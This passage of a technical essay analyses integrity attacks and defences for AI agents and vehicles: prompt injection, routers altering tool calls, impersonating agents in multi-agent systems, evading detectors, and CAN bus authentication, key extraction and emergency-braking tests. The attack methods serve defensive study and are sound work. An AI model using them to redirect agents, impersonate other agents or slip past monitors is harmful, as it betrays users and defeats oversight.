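In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page or a file. The tool reports the text accurately, but the model follows the hidden instructions. In the loop's notation, *y′* = *y* and *u′* = *u*, and the attack works because the model *f* gives a bad answer to a genuine message, as it does with an altered stop sign.

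| Attack | What the attacker changes | The model's tool call | What the user's computer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The web page or file | Harmful | The model's call |
| Altered tool call | The call in transit | Harmless | Something else |
| Altered tool result | The result in transit | Reasonable for the false result | The model's call |

Better training may help against prompt injection but, as with a changed brake command, not against an altered tool call. Luo and colleagues compared the two attacks on the Agent Security Bench, a set of test tasks for agents. Prompt injection redirected the agents in 42.6% of tasks when the hostile text was in the user's prompt, and in 28.1% when the agent came across it while working. Altering the reply in transit redirected them in 89.1%. The researchers caution that the two aren't directly comparable, because prompt injection only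 works if the model follows the hostile text, while the router changes the reply after the model has produced it.

An attacker could also combine tampering in transit with prompt injection. A router could insert hostile instructions into a tool result on its way to the model, much as RoboTack altered camera images in transit to deliver adversarial examples. A check that the result was unchanged in transit would detect this attack, but not instructions that were already on the web page when the tool fetched it.

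### Messages between agents

Some systems divide work among several agents, which send one another plans, code or arguments. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (2025) uses the term "Agent-in-the-Middle" for an attack that interferes with these messages but not with the agents themselves. The paper describes each agent by the agents it receives messages from and the agents it sends messages to.

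According to *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), messages between agents typically carry no cryptographic proof of who sent them, and agents often recognise one another only by the conversation and by descriptions of their roles. An attacker may therefore be able to impersonate an agent just by writing as it would.

Altering a message between agents works less directly than altering a tool call, because software executes any valid tool call, whereas the receiving agent's model interprets a message and may reject it. The attacker therefore has to make the altered message convincing, as in prompt injection. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (2025) criticises earlier work for relying on hand-written templates and obvious persuasion. Its own attack splits the attacker's aim into smaller goals and pursues them over several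 rounds of messages, so each change can be less conspicuous.

The attack's success should also depend on how the agents are connected. Suppose a planner sends the same plan to a programmer and a tester. If the attacker alters only the programmer's copy, the tester may notice that the code doesn't fit the plan. But the tester will approve the wrong code if the attacker alters both copies in the same way, just as a system accepts false speed readings when all its sensors agree.

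### What the user's own computer can check

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that users can install without help from a provider. Crosley gives the results, which come from artificial test commands:

- A policy gate allows downloads only from listed websites and installs only listed packages. It blocked all 1,000 malicious commands and wrongly blocked 1.0% of harmless ones. When the attacker put the malicious code on a permitted website or hid it in a local file beforehand, the gate blocked nothing.
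- Anomaly screening scores each call for suspicious features. It flagged 89.0% of plain attacks but only 50.0% of those that swapped one package name for another, and it wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless calls. For an agent that makes 200 calls a day, that would be about 13 false alarms.
- A log records each request and response. It prevents nothing, but it helps users find out afterwards what an attacker could have reached.

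Fu and colleagues got much worse results from a similar list of permitted websites and packages, which stopped only 31% to 44% of malicious calls. This is probably because 123 of their 400 calls wrote or edited files, and a malicious edit needn't mention a website or package. Most of Liu and colleagues' test commands seem to have been the kind a gate is designed to catch.

A second model did somewhat better as a reviewer when it had its own connection that bypassed the router. It stopped 39% to 64% of the malicious calls, depending on the reviewer and the type of attack. The reviewers also blocked harmless calls, which made up about half of everything the worst reviewer blocked.

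Defences against prompt injection don't transfer well either. Luo and colleagues tried CaMeL, which limits what untrusted data can make an agent do. At first it reduced the router's attack success rate from 74.6% to 14.5%, but it also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 87.2% to 37.9%. After the attackers made one change to suit the defence, their success rate rose to 50.1%.

These checks all test whether a call looks harmful, but they cannot establish that the model issued it, because the user's computer has only *u′* and no record of *u*.

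### Do providers sign their responses?

A provider could supply that record by signing each tool call, so the user's computer could check the signature before running anything. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues found that no provider protected the integrity of messages between its model and the user in this way. According to Crosley's October update, providers had still not introduced signed responses. Airia's *your ai gateway is a skeleton key*, a company blog post, reports that OpenAI doesn't sign its responses and that Anthropic signs the blocks containing its models' extended reasoning, but not their text or tool calls.

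Signing tool calls seems to add little technical overhead. Luo and colleagues built a system in which a program in front of the model signs the calls and another beside the agent checks them. It rejected every altered call in their tests and added about 3 milliseconds to a response that typically took almost 18 seconds. They signed only the parts that determine what the agent does, because honest routers often rearrange the rest of a message, which would invalidate a signature on the whole message.

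A signature on the response does not protect secrets in the request, which the router has already read. Users also have to wait for providers to adopt signing.

### Running the router in sealed hardware

Xie and colleagues' alternative, AEGIS, needs no cooperation from providers. It runs the part of the router that handles readable messages in an enclave, a section of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Even the machine's owner can't read or change what happens inside.

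Isolation alone wouldn't help if the operator put a malicious program in the enclave, so the user also has to check which program is running:

1. The operator publishes the program's source code. The user, or a coding agent acting for them, inspects it, builds it, and calculates a fingerprint that identifies that exact program.
2. At the start of a session, a small program on the user's computer sends the enclave a fresh random number. The hardware returns a signed statement, called an attestation, that contains this number, the fingerprint of the running program and the identity of the encrypted connection.
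3. If anything fails to match, the user's computer sends no prompt.
4. If everything matches, the enclave passes the request to a provider on a fixed list and returns the reply unchanged.

The rest of the router stays outside the enclave and handles accounts and billing. It receives information such as the number of tokens used, but not the messages.

Agents often receive replies in pieces and may act on a tool call before the rest arrives. A signature that covers the whole reply would come too late to stop them. In AEGIS, the encrypted connection to the enclave protects each piece as it arrives.

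Xie and colleagues reproduced the main abuses that Liu and colleagues described: altered commands, swapped packages, attacks with hidden triggers, and theft of credentials. All of them worked on an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS. With AEGIS, the router added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, of which the enclave and its checks accounted for 2.0. Opening a session took another 12 milliseconds. The delay grew to 183 milliseconds for a 4-megabyte request, but the model calls in their tests typically took about a second.

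Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, propose a related design that also gives the user a signed record of the request's route, the provider's reported usage and the charge. This addresses a different kind of dishonesty, false billing, since an ordinary router writes the records that justify its bills.

Under AEGIS, the operator can still refuse or delay requests and see the size and timing of the encrypted messages. Xie and colleagues warn that an observer can sometimes reconstruct a reply's text from the lengths of its pieces, which AEGIS doesn't disguise. Researchers have broken other enclaves through hardware flaws.

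The guarantee also depends on how well the code is inspected. The sensitive part has 851 lines, few enough to review realistically. Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in a small test version and asked two coding agents to find them. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. These results are encouraging, but a malicious operator would try to hide a fault better than the researchers did, and would need reviewers to miss only one.

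The design assumes that the provider and its model are honest. If a prompt injection causes the model to issue a harmful call, the enclave delivers that call unchanged.

The operator also has to choose to install the system, and one who profits from stolen credentials has no reason to. Users can protect themselves by refusing any router that can't produce a valid attestation, but this would also exclude all the honest routers that don't have the system.

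## What does authenticating the messages protect, and what does it leave open?

Cars can authenticate commands much as a model provider could sign tool calls. If the sender attaches an authentication tag and a counter to each brake command, the brake unit can reject messages that an attacker has changed, forged or replayed. But an attacker can still block messages, and the tag doesn't show that a command is sensible.

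### How a brake unit checks a command

Suppose a manufacturer installs the same secret key in a car's driver assistant and brake unit. The assistant is about to send "brake at 6 m/s²" as message number 1,042.

1. The assistant puts the key, the type of message, the command and the number 1,042 into a formula. The result is the tag, which nobody can feasibly calculate without the key.
2. The assistant sends the command, the tag and, to save space, only the last two digits of the number, "42".
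3. The brake unit last accepted number 1,041. It takes the next number that ends in 42, which is 1,042, and calculates the tag itself.
4. If the tags match, the brake unit carries out the command and stores 1,042 as the last accepted number. If they don't, it discards the message.

An attacker who changes 6 to 2 can't calculate the tag for the changed message. The attacker could instead record message 942, whose number also ends in 42, and resend it with its original tag. But the brake unit calculates the tag using 1,142, the next number after 1,042 that ends in 42, so the tags don't match and it discards the recording.

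| Move | Does a tag with a counter stop it? |
|---|---|
| Read | No, unless the sender also encrypts the message |
| Block | No, although a later message reveals a gap in the numbers |
| Change | Yes, unless the attacker guesses the new tag |
| Invent | Yes, unless the attacker guesses the tag |
| Replay | Yes, if the receiver remembers the last number it accepted |
| Delay | Only if a later message has already arrived |

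*Replay-Protected Authenticated Encryption for CAN FD with Ascon-AEAD128 and Flash-Persisted Freshness* (Krishnamoorthy and Nandha, 2026) reports a laboratory bench test of this kind of protection. The bench used CAN FD, a newer version of CAN whose messages hold up to 64 bytes of data instead of 8. One unit sent another an engine torque command every 10 milliseconds. A separate device without the key recorded ten commands for 75% torque during a highway part of the driving schedule, then replayed them during city braking, when the genuine commands were for 0%.

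The unprotected receiver acted on all ten replays. The protected one rejected all ten and accepted all 32,978 genuine commands. Both units ran on one chip, and the researchers tested altered messages only in simulation.

The weakness in the delay row matters for braking because the counter shows the order of messages but not their age. If an attacker holds back a brake command and every command after it, the brake unit will accept the first one whenever it arrives. Even half a second's delay can be enough to injure a pedestrian. Krishnamoorthy and Nandha therefore recommend a separate timing check for any message with a deadline.

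### Why the tags in cars are short

The car industry's version is Secure Onboard Communication (SecOC), from AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that writes software standards. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* (2024) follows essentially the steps above and allows a time stamp instead of a counter. SecOC authenticates messages but doesn't encrypt them.

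The formula that AUTOSAR suggests produces a 128-bit tag, but a classic CAN message holds only 64 bits of data. Senders therefore transmit only part of the tag. AUTOSAR defines three standard profiles:

| Profile | Tag bits sent | Counter bits sent | Stops replay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 8 | Yes |
| 2 | 24 | None, and no counter at all | No |
| 3, for CAN | 28 | 4 | Yes |

Profiles 1 and 3 leave 32 bits for the command. If that isn't enough, the sender can put the tag in a second message, which uses more of the bus's bandwidth.

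A random guess at a 24-bit tag has a 1 in 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) chance of being right. At one try every 10 milliseconds, an attacker needs about 47 hours on average to guess correctly. The chance of success during an hour's drive is about 2%. The average rises to 31 days with a 28-bit tag and almost 6 billion years with a 64-bit tag.

These averages assume that the receiver checks each message against one counter value. AUTOSAR lets it try several, in case its counter no longer matches the sender's. A receiver that tried four would give the attacker four chances per message and cut the 47 hours to about 12.

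An attacker who guesses a tag correctly gets one message accepted. If genuine brake commands arrive every 10 milliseconds, a single false command to brake at 6 m/s² changes the car's speed by about 0.06 m/s before the next genuine one replaces it. Short tags are riskier for commands that only need to arrive once, such as a command to unlock the doors.

### What to do after repeated failures

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends limiting the number of failed checks for each key and then retiring the key. NIST's *Block Cipher Modes* gives a rule for the tag's length in bits:

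length ≥ log₂(failures allowed / acceptable risk).

The acceptable risk is the probability that the system accepts a false message before someone retires the key. If that is one in a million, a 24-bit tag allows 16 failures, which an attacker sending 100 messages a second would reach in 0.16 seconds. A 28-bit tag allows 256. NIST considers 64 bits sufficient for most applications and permits shorter tags only after a careful risk analysis. In January 2025, NIST (2025) proposed a minimum of 32 bits, which is more than any of AUTOSAR's three profiles provides.

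Retiring a key after 16 failures would be hard on the road. It would also let an attacker disable automatic braking by sending 16 bad messages. The Jeep that Valasek and Miller attacked had a similar weakness, because it switched off collision prevention when it received contradictory commands.

A brake unit should therefore discard each false message but keep accepting valid ones. It should also count the failures and, after a set number, warn the driver, record the event and request a new key. This slightly raises the risk that an attacker's guess succeeds, but it keeps the brakes working.

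AUTOSAR's specification requires the receiver to discard a message that still fails the check after the permitted number of attempts, but leaves other software to monitor repeated failures. It also includes an optional override that lets through messages that fail the check, so an attacker who could switch it on wouldn't need to guess a valid authentication code.

### Keys taken from a production car

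In *My Car, My Keys*, Hogan and Melching explain how they extracted SecOC keys from a car's power steering unit. Hackaday's *Extracting SecOC Keys from a 2021 Toyota RAV4 Prime* (2024) identifies the car as one of the first with SecOC. The researchers wanted to use OpenPilot, the driver assistant that Zhou and colleagues attacked in simulation, but it couldn't steer the car without valid tags.

They first considered a man-in-the-middle attack at the gateway between the camera, which sends the steering commands, and the steering unit. But the steering unit checks the tags itself, so altering messages at the gateway would have failed. They also found no fault in how the unit implemented SecOC.

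The researchers could read the unit's keys because it stored them unencrypted in ordinary memory and its update function had a weakness. Each car had different keys, so one car's keys wouldn't work in another. Every recent model they tested had the update weakness, but only two models stored their keys unencrypted. Newer units use a hardware security module, a protected part of the chip that calculates tags without releasing the key.

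The steering unit also accepted an older value of one of its counters after a restart. That might let an attacker replay messages from an earlier journey, although Hogan and Melching don't report trying it.

Hardware modules make keys harder to steal, but an attacker can also remove the authentication check. According to *Toyota's Sword in Rock situation*, an enthusiasts' page on GitHub, someone published modified firmware in August 2026 that makes one steering unit skip the check. Hogan and Melching recommend secure boot, which prevents a unit from starting with unauthorised firmware.

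### False data with a valid tag

A brake unit needs the key to check a tag, and the same key can create one. If several units share a key, each can impersonate the others. In *SoK*, a review of 150 papers on CAN security, Serag, Tang and colleagues (2025) call this the most fundamental problem with cryptography on a shared bus. If the radio had the key to check speed messages, an attacker who took over the radio could send false speeds with valid tags.

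A separate key for each pair of units would prevent this, but the sender might have to transmit the same message several times. Public-key signatures would also work, because only the sender would hold the signing key. However, AUTOSAR points out that signatures, unlike tags, cannot be shortened, and Serag and colleagues consider them often impractical for the small processors in cars.

Hogan and Melching suggest using a different key for each type of message, with hardware that lets a unit either create tags with that key or check them, but not both. The radio could then check speed messages without being able to send them. This requires chips that can enforce that limit and store enough keys.

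Newer networks have the same weakness. *Robust Multicast Origin Authentication in MACsec and CANsec for Automotive Scenarios* (2025) examines MACsec, which protects car Ethernet, and CANsec, which protects CAN XL, the next generation of CAN. Neither proves which unit sent a message that goes to several receivers.

Even a perfect key system can't help if the legitimate sender is compromised, as when a brake's own controller tags a false report. According to Serag and colleagues, the only way to detect this is to compare the values with how the rest of the car is behaving. The same applies to a command that the attacker changes inside the driver assistant before the assistant calculates the tag.

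False data can also enter before there is a message to authenticate. Higgins, Jha and colleagues (2025) note in *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles* that physical attacks on sensors bypass authentication and encryption for this reason. Shoukry and colleagues used a magnetic coil to falsify wheel speed readings. An authentication tag on those readings would have confirmed only that they came from the right sensor.

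| Where the attacker acts | Example | Does the tag reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sensor | A coil beside a wheel-speed sensor | No |
| In the sender, before the tag | A compromised driver assistant | No |
| On the wiring | A device behind a headlight | Yes, if it has no key |
| In another unit with the same key | A compromised radio | No |
| In the receiver | Firmware that skips the check | No |

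Many systems have no tags. To add them, older cars would need new software in both the sender and the receiver, and some would need new hardware. CAN also connects industrial machines, aircraft systems and medical devices. Modbus, the industrial protocol that FrostyGoop used against heating controllers in Lviv, has no authentication in its ordinary form. Operators can put such equipment behind a protected network connection, but an attacker who gets past that connection can still send commands the controllers will accept.

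### Blocking, restarts and cost

The largest remaining gap on the wiring itself is that attackers can still block messages. Serag and colleagues examined 107 papers proposing defences, of which 88 mainly protected integrity and only 5 mainly protected availability. They also found four ways to disrupt communication by exploiting CAN's basic rules. All four would work on most CAN systems, and the researchers found no effective defence against any of them.

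One partial remedy is to limit how often each unit can send. *CAN Disabler* (2026) describes a filter inside the hardware that connects a unit to the bus. If the limit for a message is one every 2 milliseconds, the filter holds back extra copies, so a compromised unit can't flood the bus. The filter added at most 6.25 microseconds of delay. It would not stop an attacker who had wired their own device to the bus, as the car thieves did.

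Counters that block replayed messages can also block genuine ones. In Krishnamoorthy and Nandha's design, each unit regularly saves a number higher than any it has used and resumes from that number after a restart, so old messages don't become valid again. But if only the receiver restarts, it may reject up to 1,536 genuine messages while the sender's counter catches up, which at 100 messages a second means about 15 seconds without automatic braking.

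Saving the number more often reduces the loss to 24 messages, or about a quarter of a second, but wears out the memory sooner. If the sender restarts about 64 times before the receiver accepts another message, the two fall out of sync and the prototype can't recover. An attacker who could keep restarting the sender might therefore block its commands permanently. The researchers did not test that case.

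In simulation, encrypting and checking a message added only about 1.3 microseconds. The longer message matters more, because it occupies the bus for 386 microseconds, compared with 154 for the bare command. A car at 50 km/h travels about 3 millimetres in the extra time, so the delay is harmless for braking. But 25 such commands, each sent 100 times a second, would use 96% of the bus's capacity instead of 38%.

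Tags also complicate repairs. Toyota's service bulletin *ECU Security Key Writing* (2020, later extended) covers eight models from the 2021 to 2023 model years. When a mechanic replaces certain control units in these cars, the new unit can't communicate until the mechanic writes a security key to it.

### What the rules require

In countries that apply UN Regulation 155, a vehicle must meet cybersecurity requirements to be approved for sale. The manufacturer must run a certified system for managing cyber risks and show that it has assessed and reduced the risks to each vehicle type. In the European Union, the regulation has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

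An annex to the regulation lists threats and matching protections. For man-in-the-middle and replay attacks, the vehicle must verify the authenticity and integrity of the messages it receives. For malicious messages on internal wiring such as the CAN bus, the annex says only that manufacturers should consider measures to detect them. The annex also requires security controls for stored keys. The regulation does not name SecOC or set a tag length, so a manufacturer can comply without putting a tag on every brake command.

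ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard from 2021, establishes cybersecurity engineering processes for vehicle development, according to *Deterministic Runtime-Adaptive CAN Routing Diversity for Replay Attack Mitigation* (2026). Engineers have to identify threats, rate the risks and decide how to treat them, from the first design until the vehicle goes out of service. A team could conclude that brake commands need tags, but the standard doesn't require them.

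Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closer to addressing output attacks. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. For systems that keep learning, it also requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs will feed back into future inputs. As adopted in 2024, the Act's rules were to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

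Article 15 does not apply directly to cars. The Act leaves them to vehicle approval law, but requires the Commission to take the Act's standards for high-risk systems into account when it writes new vehicle rules. A hospital's diagnostic model is much more likely to fall under Article 15 than a car's automatic braking system.

OWASP has a specific control for the integrity of a model's inputs and outputs at run time, and groups it with the conventional measures it recommends for the whole system around the model. It puts human oversight and limits on what a model may do in a separate group, for models that behave in unwanted ways. A braking system needs both kinds of control, because an authentication tag protects any command the model sends, even a mistaken one.

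## Which checks work when the messages cannot be trusted?

An authentication tag can't expose a false report from the brake's own controller. While there is still room to stop, the car needs other evidence of what is happening, from a source the attacker hasn't compromised.

### An independent distance sensor

In the earlier example, a car travelling at 20 m/s is 50 metres from an obstacle. Its brake is not working, but the feedback shows a deceleration of 6 m/s². Suppose the car also has a distance sensor with its own wiring. After *t* seconds, the sensor's reading is 3*t*² metres shorter than the distance the controller calculates from the feedback.

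If the car raises an alarm when the difference reaches 2 metres, the alarm comes after √(2/3) = 0.82 seconds. The obstacle is then 33.7 metres away, and a separate backup brake of the same strength needs 33.3 metres. The car stops with about 30 centimetres to spare. A higher threshold loses the case:

| Threshold | Time of alarm | Distance left | Result with a separate backup brake |
|---|---|---|---|
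| 1 m | 0.58 s | 38.5 m | The car stops 5.1 m short |
| 2 m | 0.82 s | 33.7 m | The car stops 0.3 m short |
| 3 m | 1.00 s | 30.0 m | The car hits the obstacle at 23 km/h |
| 5 m | 1.29 s | 24.2 m | The car hits the obstacle at 38 km/h |

These figures assume that the backup brake works instantly. If it took 0.2 seconds to start, the car with the 2-metre threshold would hit the obstacle at about 24 km/h.

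A lower threshold leaves more time to respond but produces more false alarms. If the sensor takes 20 readings a second and its errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, chance alone produces a difference of more than 2 metres about once every 13 minutes, and a difference of more than 1 metre almost once a second. A false alarm does little harm if the car runs this comparison only during a stop that it has already ordered, since the worst result is that a second brake is applied along with the first.

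A radar would do better, because it measures the closing speed directly. The gap between the real and calculated speeds grows by 6 m/s every second, so it reaches 2 m/s after a third of a second, when the car still has 43 metres left. A watermark may need many seconds of readings to expose a recording.

None of this helps if the backup relies on the same failed brake. The car detects the fault but still hits the obstacle at 72 km/h. The same happens if the command to the backup brake travels over wiring where the attacker can block it.

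### Emergency braking with clean and corrupted data

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, measured how much an independent sensor helps automatic emergency braking (AEB). They ran the driver assistant OpenPilot in the MetaDrive driving simulator. They changed the output of OpenPilot's perception model by amounts reported in earlier studies of adversarial patches, rather than putting patches in front of the camera, so the experiment also tests what happens when someone alters a model's output.

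Their emergency braking used a time-to-collision rule. The time to collision is the gap to the vehicle in front divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. The system compares it with three thresholds that depend on the car's own speed *v*, in metres per second:

- Below *v*/3.8 seconds, it brakes at 90% of full force.
- Below *v*/5.8 seconds, it brakes at 95%.
- Below *v*/9.8 seconds, it brakes fully.

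At 50 mph (22.4 m/s), the thresholds are 5.9, 3.9 and 2.3 seconds. If the car ahead is doing 30 mph, the gap closes at 8.9 m/s. The next table shows what happens if an attacker adds 38 metres to a true gap of 20 metres.

| | True data | False data |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 20 m | 58 m |
| Time to collision | 2.2 s | 6.5 s |
| Response | Full braking | No braking |

The system might still sound a collision warning. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the source of the 38 metres, gives a warning formula that would trigger at 7.5 seconds in this situation. That is 2.2 seconds before the crash, too late for a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react.

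The example shows a single moment, but in the experiment the false addition grew as the gap closed. It was 10 metres when the attack began at a gap of 80 metres, 15 metres at a gap of 25, and 38 metres at a gap of 20. A car that kept closing at the same speed would have braked earlier, at a true gap of about 43 metres. But OpenPilot normally slows down as it approaches another vehicle, and a lower closing speed means a longer time to collision. This is probably why the corrupted system so rarely braked.

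Chen and colleagues simulated six traffic situations, such as a vehicle cutting in or the vehicle ahead braking to a stop. The car cruised at 50 mph and started 60 or 230 metres behind the vehicle in front. They repeated each combination of situation and starting distance ten times, giving 120 runs for each attack under each set of defences. One attack falsified the distance to the vehicle in front, another changed OpenPilot's planned steering curve by 3%, and a third did both. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision or with the car out of its lane.

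| Defence | False distance | False steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (AEB off) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AEB using the corrupted data | 80.8% | 60.0% | 74.2% |
| AEB using an independent sensor | 0% | 59.2% | 58.3% |
| Driver who reacts in 2.5 s, no AEB | 60.0% | 51.7% | 30.8% |

The driver's 60% comes from the share of accidents prevented, which was 40%. The accident rates in the same row of the paper's results add up to only 52%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

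Against false distances, the effectiveness of automatic emergency braking (AEB) depended almost entirely on whether its data were independent. The AEB that used corrupted data braked in only 19.2% of the runs and prevented the same share of accidents, because the data rarely indicated a need to brake. In the runs without any defence, the car gradually closed in on the vehicle ahead until, at about 2 metres, OpenPilot stopped detecting that vehicle and accelerated into it.

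The perfect score calls for some caution because the simulation assumed that the independent sensor had no faults and was out of the attacker's reach. OpenPilot also crashed in 12 of 120 runs without any attack, ten of them when the vehicle ahead braked suddenly to a stop, so the attack did not cause all of the accidents that AEB prevented.

An independent distance sensor is much less useful against false steering, because it doesn't measure where the lane is. AEB still prevented about 40% of the steering accidents. According to Chen and colleagues, this happened because the car accelerated towards the vehicle ahead, which triggered the brakes before the car left its lane. On an empty road, AEB would not have braked.

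Careful attackers also do better than crude ones. Zhou, Chen and colleagues altered the camera's image of the vehicle ahead so that the estimated distance shrank too slowly, without a sudden jump. The attack caused a collision every time with no safety features active, and succeeded 82.6% of the time with a simulated driver and safety features in place. The same defences stopped every attack that used random changes or a standard method for making adversarial examples. Zhou and colleagues attacked the images partly because they expected AEB or the driver to catch a direct change to the model's output or the command sooner.

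### Drivers and human confirmation

A driver looking through the windscreen is also an independent sensor, and is hard to hack. But the driver may respond too slowly, since the car in the braking example reaches the obstacle in 2.5 seconds.

Chen and colleagues repeated their simulations with faster and slower drivers and no other defence. The figures are the share of accidents that the driver prevented.

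| Reaction time | False distance | False steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 53.3% | 77.5% | 70.8% |
| 2.5 s | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| 3.5 s | 41.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |

Quick reactions help most against false steering, where the car may leave its lane within a second or two. Against false distances, even a simulated driver who reacted in one second failed almost half the time. That rate seems too high, because the simulated driver considered a gap unsafe only when it was shorter than a car's length, and many real drivers would brake sooner. The other triggers for braking were a warning, excessive speed, sudden acceleration or another vehicle cutting in. The simulation also leaves out distractions such as phones, which would make real drivers do worse.

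A stricter form of human control requires a person's approval before a command takes effect. This would defeat the purpose of AEB, which exists for drivers who haven't reacted. Approval suits decisions that can wait, such as a coding agent's request to install a package, where a ten-second delay does little harm. The person must see the command that the machine will carry out. If the approval screen shows *u* and the attacker changes it to *u′* afterwards, the approval gives no protection. Approval also fails if the person relies on false readings, as the operators at Natanz did.

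People who have to approve hundreds of harmless commands will probably stop reading them, so it makes more sense to require approval only for commands that are rare, hard to undo and not urgent.

### Limits at the last stage before the actuator

A limit on commands works even if nobody detects the attack, because the last component before the actuator rejects any value outside a fixed range, whoever sent it. OpenPilot's Panda adapter, for example, rejects commands to accelerate at more than 2 m/s² or brake at more than 3.5 m/s².

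Such a limit catches extreme commands and gives the driver more time. During a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, false acceleration at 2 m/s² adds 5 m/s to the car's speed, compared with 12.5 m/s at 5 m/s².

A limit on command size misses any command that is ordinary in size but wrong for the situation. The 2022 attack on OpenPilot's commands stayed within such limits and still caused hazards in most runs. A size limit also can't catch missing braking, since a command of 0 m/s² is within any range. To reject that command, the adapter would need a rule such as "brake if the gap is below 20 metres" and a trustworthy gap measurement, which again requires the independent sensor.

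Limiting how hard the driver assistant can brake lengthens the stopping distance. A car braking at 3.5 m/s² needs 57 metres to stop from 20 m/s. In the braking example, it would hit the obstacle at about 25 km/h, even with a working brake and unaltered feedback. Emergency braking therefore has to be exempt from the driver assistant's limit, but an attacker who can send commands through the exempt path can order hard braking on an empty road.

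The position of the check also matters. Panda can inspect what OpenPilot sends, but an attacker connected to the car's wiring on the other side of Panda can send commands that bypass it. The brake unit is the best place for a limit, provided its firmware is sound.

Chen and colleagues copied Panda's limits into their simulation but didn't test them alone, so the nearest comparison is between a driver with the limits and one without them. Adding the limits raised the share of accidents prevented from 40.0% to 45.0% when the attacker falsified distances. It lowered the share slightly when the attacker falsified steering, from 48.3% to 45.8%, and sharply when the attacker falsified both, from 69.2% to 38.3%.

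The driver did even worse with the limits and no AEB than in combination with AEB, where the figure was 50% to 51.7%. The paper mainly attributes the poor result with AEB to the rule that AEB overrides the driver, because AEB brakes while the driver is trying to steer back into the lane. That rule can't be the whole explanation, since it doesn't apply without AEB. Either the limits somehow interfered with the driver or something else differed between the runs. At the least, the results show that defences which help separately can interfere with one another, so designers need to test them together.

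### A military robot that learned to recognise one attack

Run-time anomaly detection looks for signs of an attack in the data that a machine produces while it is working. Santoso and Finn's *Trusted Operations of a Military Ground Robot* describes a test on a physical GVR-BOT, a tracked research robot developed by the US Army. The robot runs the first version of the Robot Operating System, which neither encrypts messages between programs nor checks where they come from.

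The researchers carried out a man-in-the-middle attack on the robot's movement commands. Normally one program passes the operator's commands from a handheld controller to another program, which drives the motors. The attack replaced these commands with unrelated data from the program that handles the robot's motion sensor. The operator's signals still reached the robot, but it no longer followed them.

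A recording lasted ten minutes, and the attack started halfway through. Every 0.1 seconds it captured 33 values, including the commanded and actual speeds, motor currents and battery level. The researchers turned short stretches of these values into small coloured images and trained a neural network to classify each as normal operation or attack. They used half the data for training and half for testing. To reduce false alarms, they also tried requiring three identical results in a row.

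Every version of the network flagged all the attack data, but the versions differed in how often they flagged normal data. The last two columns are calculated from the sample length. They show how long each version needs to produce a result and how far a car at 20 m/s would travel in that time.

| Data per verdict | Verdicts required | Normal data wrongly flagged | Shortest time to alarm | Distance at 20 m/s |
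|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1 | 3.6% | 0.1 s | 2 m |
| 0.1 s | 3 | 1.6% | 0.3 s | 6 m |
| 0.5 s | 1 | 0.4% | 0.5 s | 10 m |
| 0.5 s | 3 | 0% | 1.5 s | 30 m |

At ten verdicts a second, a false-alarm rate of 1.6% means a false alarm about every six seconds, and the machine would be unusable if each one stopped it. The version without false alarms takes 1.5 seconds, which is too slow for the braking example, where the backup brake has to take over within 0.83 seconds. A robot at walking pace would travel 3 metres in 1.5 seconds, which may well be acceptable.

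The test was also easy. The network trained on the same attack it later had to detect, and that attack was crude, because a robot that doesn't follow commands produces an obvious mismatch between commanded and actual speed. The results don't show that the network would detect a subtler or new attack.

The attack always occupied the second half of the recording. The 33 values included battery charge and motor temperature, which drift as the robot runs, so the network could have learned partly to tell a fresh battery from a used one. Santoso and Finn describe no test in which the attack came first, which would have ruled this out.

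In the paper's experiment, the network classified 99% of the data correctly, but no step stopped the attack or gave control back to the operator. Mobility Engineering Tech's news article *New Cyber Algorithm Shuts Down Malicious Robotic Attacks* reports the 99% as the algorithm's success rate in preventing the attack, and says the algorithm shuts an attack down in seconds.

Chen and colleagues did test a detector that takes action. They trained a network on driving data to predict the right accelerator and steering commands, and compared its predictions with OpenPilot's commands 100 times a second. The detector keeps a running total *S*:

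new *S* = max(0, old *S* + difference − *b*).

The allowance *b* absorbs ordinary disagreements. If *S* exceeds a threshold, the network's own commands replace OpenPilot's until the two agree again. A difference that stays slightly above *b* will eventually push *S* over the threshold, but an attacker who keeps the difference below *b* can continue indefinitely without triggering the switch.

Correctly detecting an attack helps little if the system has no good response, and here the replacement driver was the weak part. When the car received false distances, forward collisions fell from 82.5% of runs to 1.7%, but the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it in 65.8%, up from 17.5%. These failures occurred even though Chen and colleagues gave the network clean data from an assumed independent sensor.

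### Choosing a safe state

When a system can't trust its data, it can fall back to a safe state, which designers pick in advance because little can go wrong there. The military robot can often stop, and an industrial heater can usually switch off for a few minutes.

A moving car has no such simple option. Suppose a false alarm makes it brake at 6 m/s² from 20 m/s, and the driver behind, travelling at the same speed, takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. The second car travels 50 metres before it starts to slow down, so it needs a gap of at least 50 metres to avoid a collision, and few drivers leave that much. A car stopped in a lane is also a hazard to everyone who arrives later.

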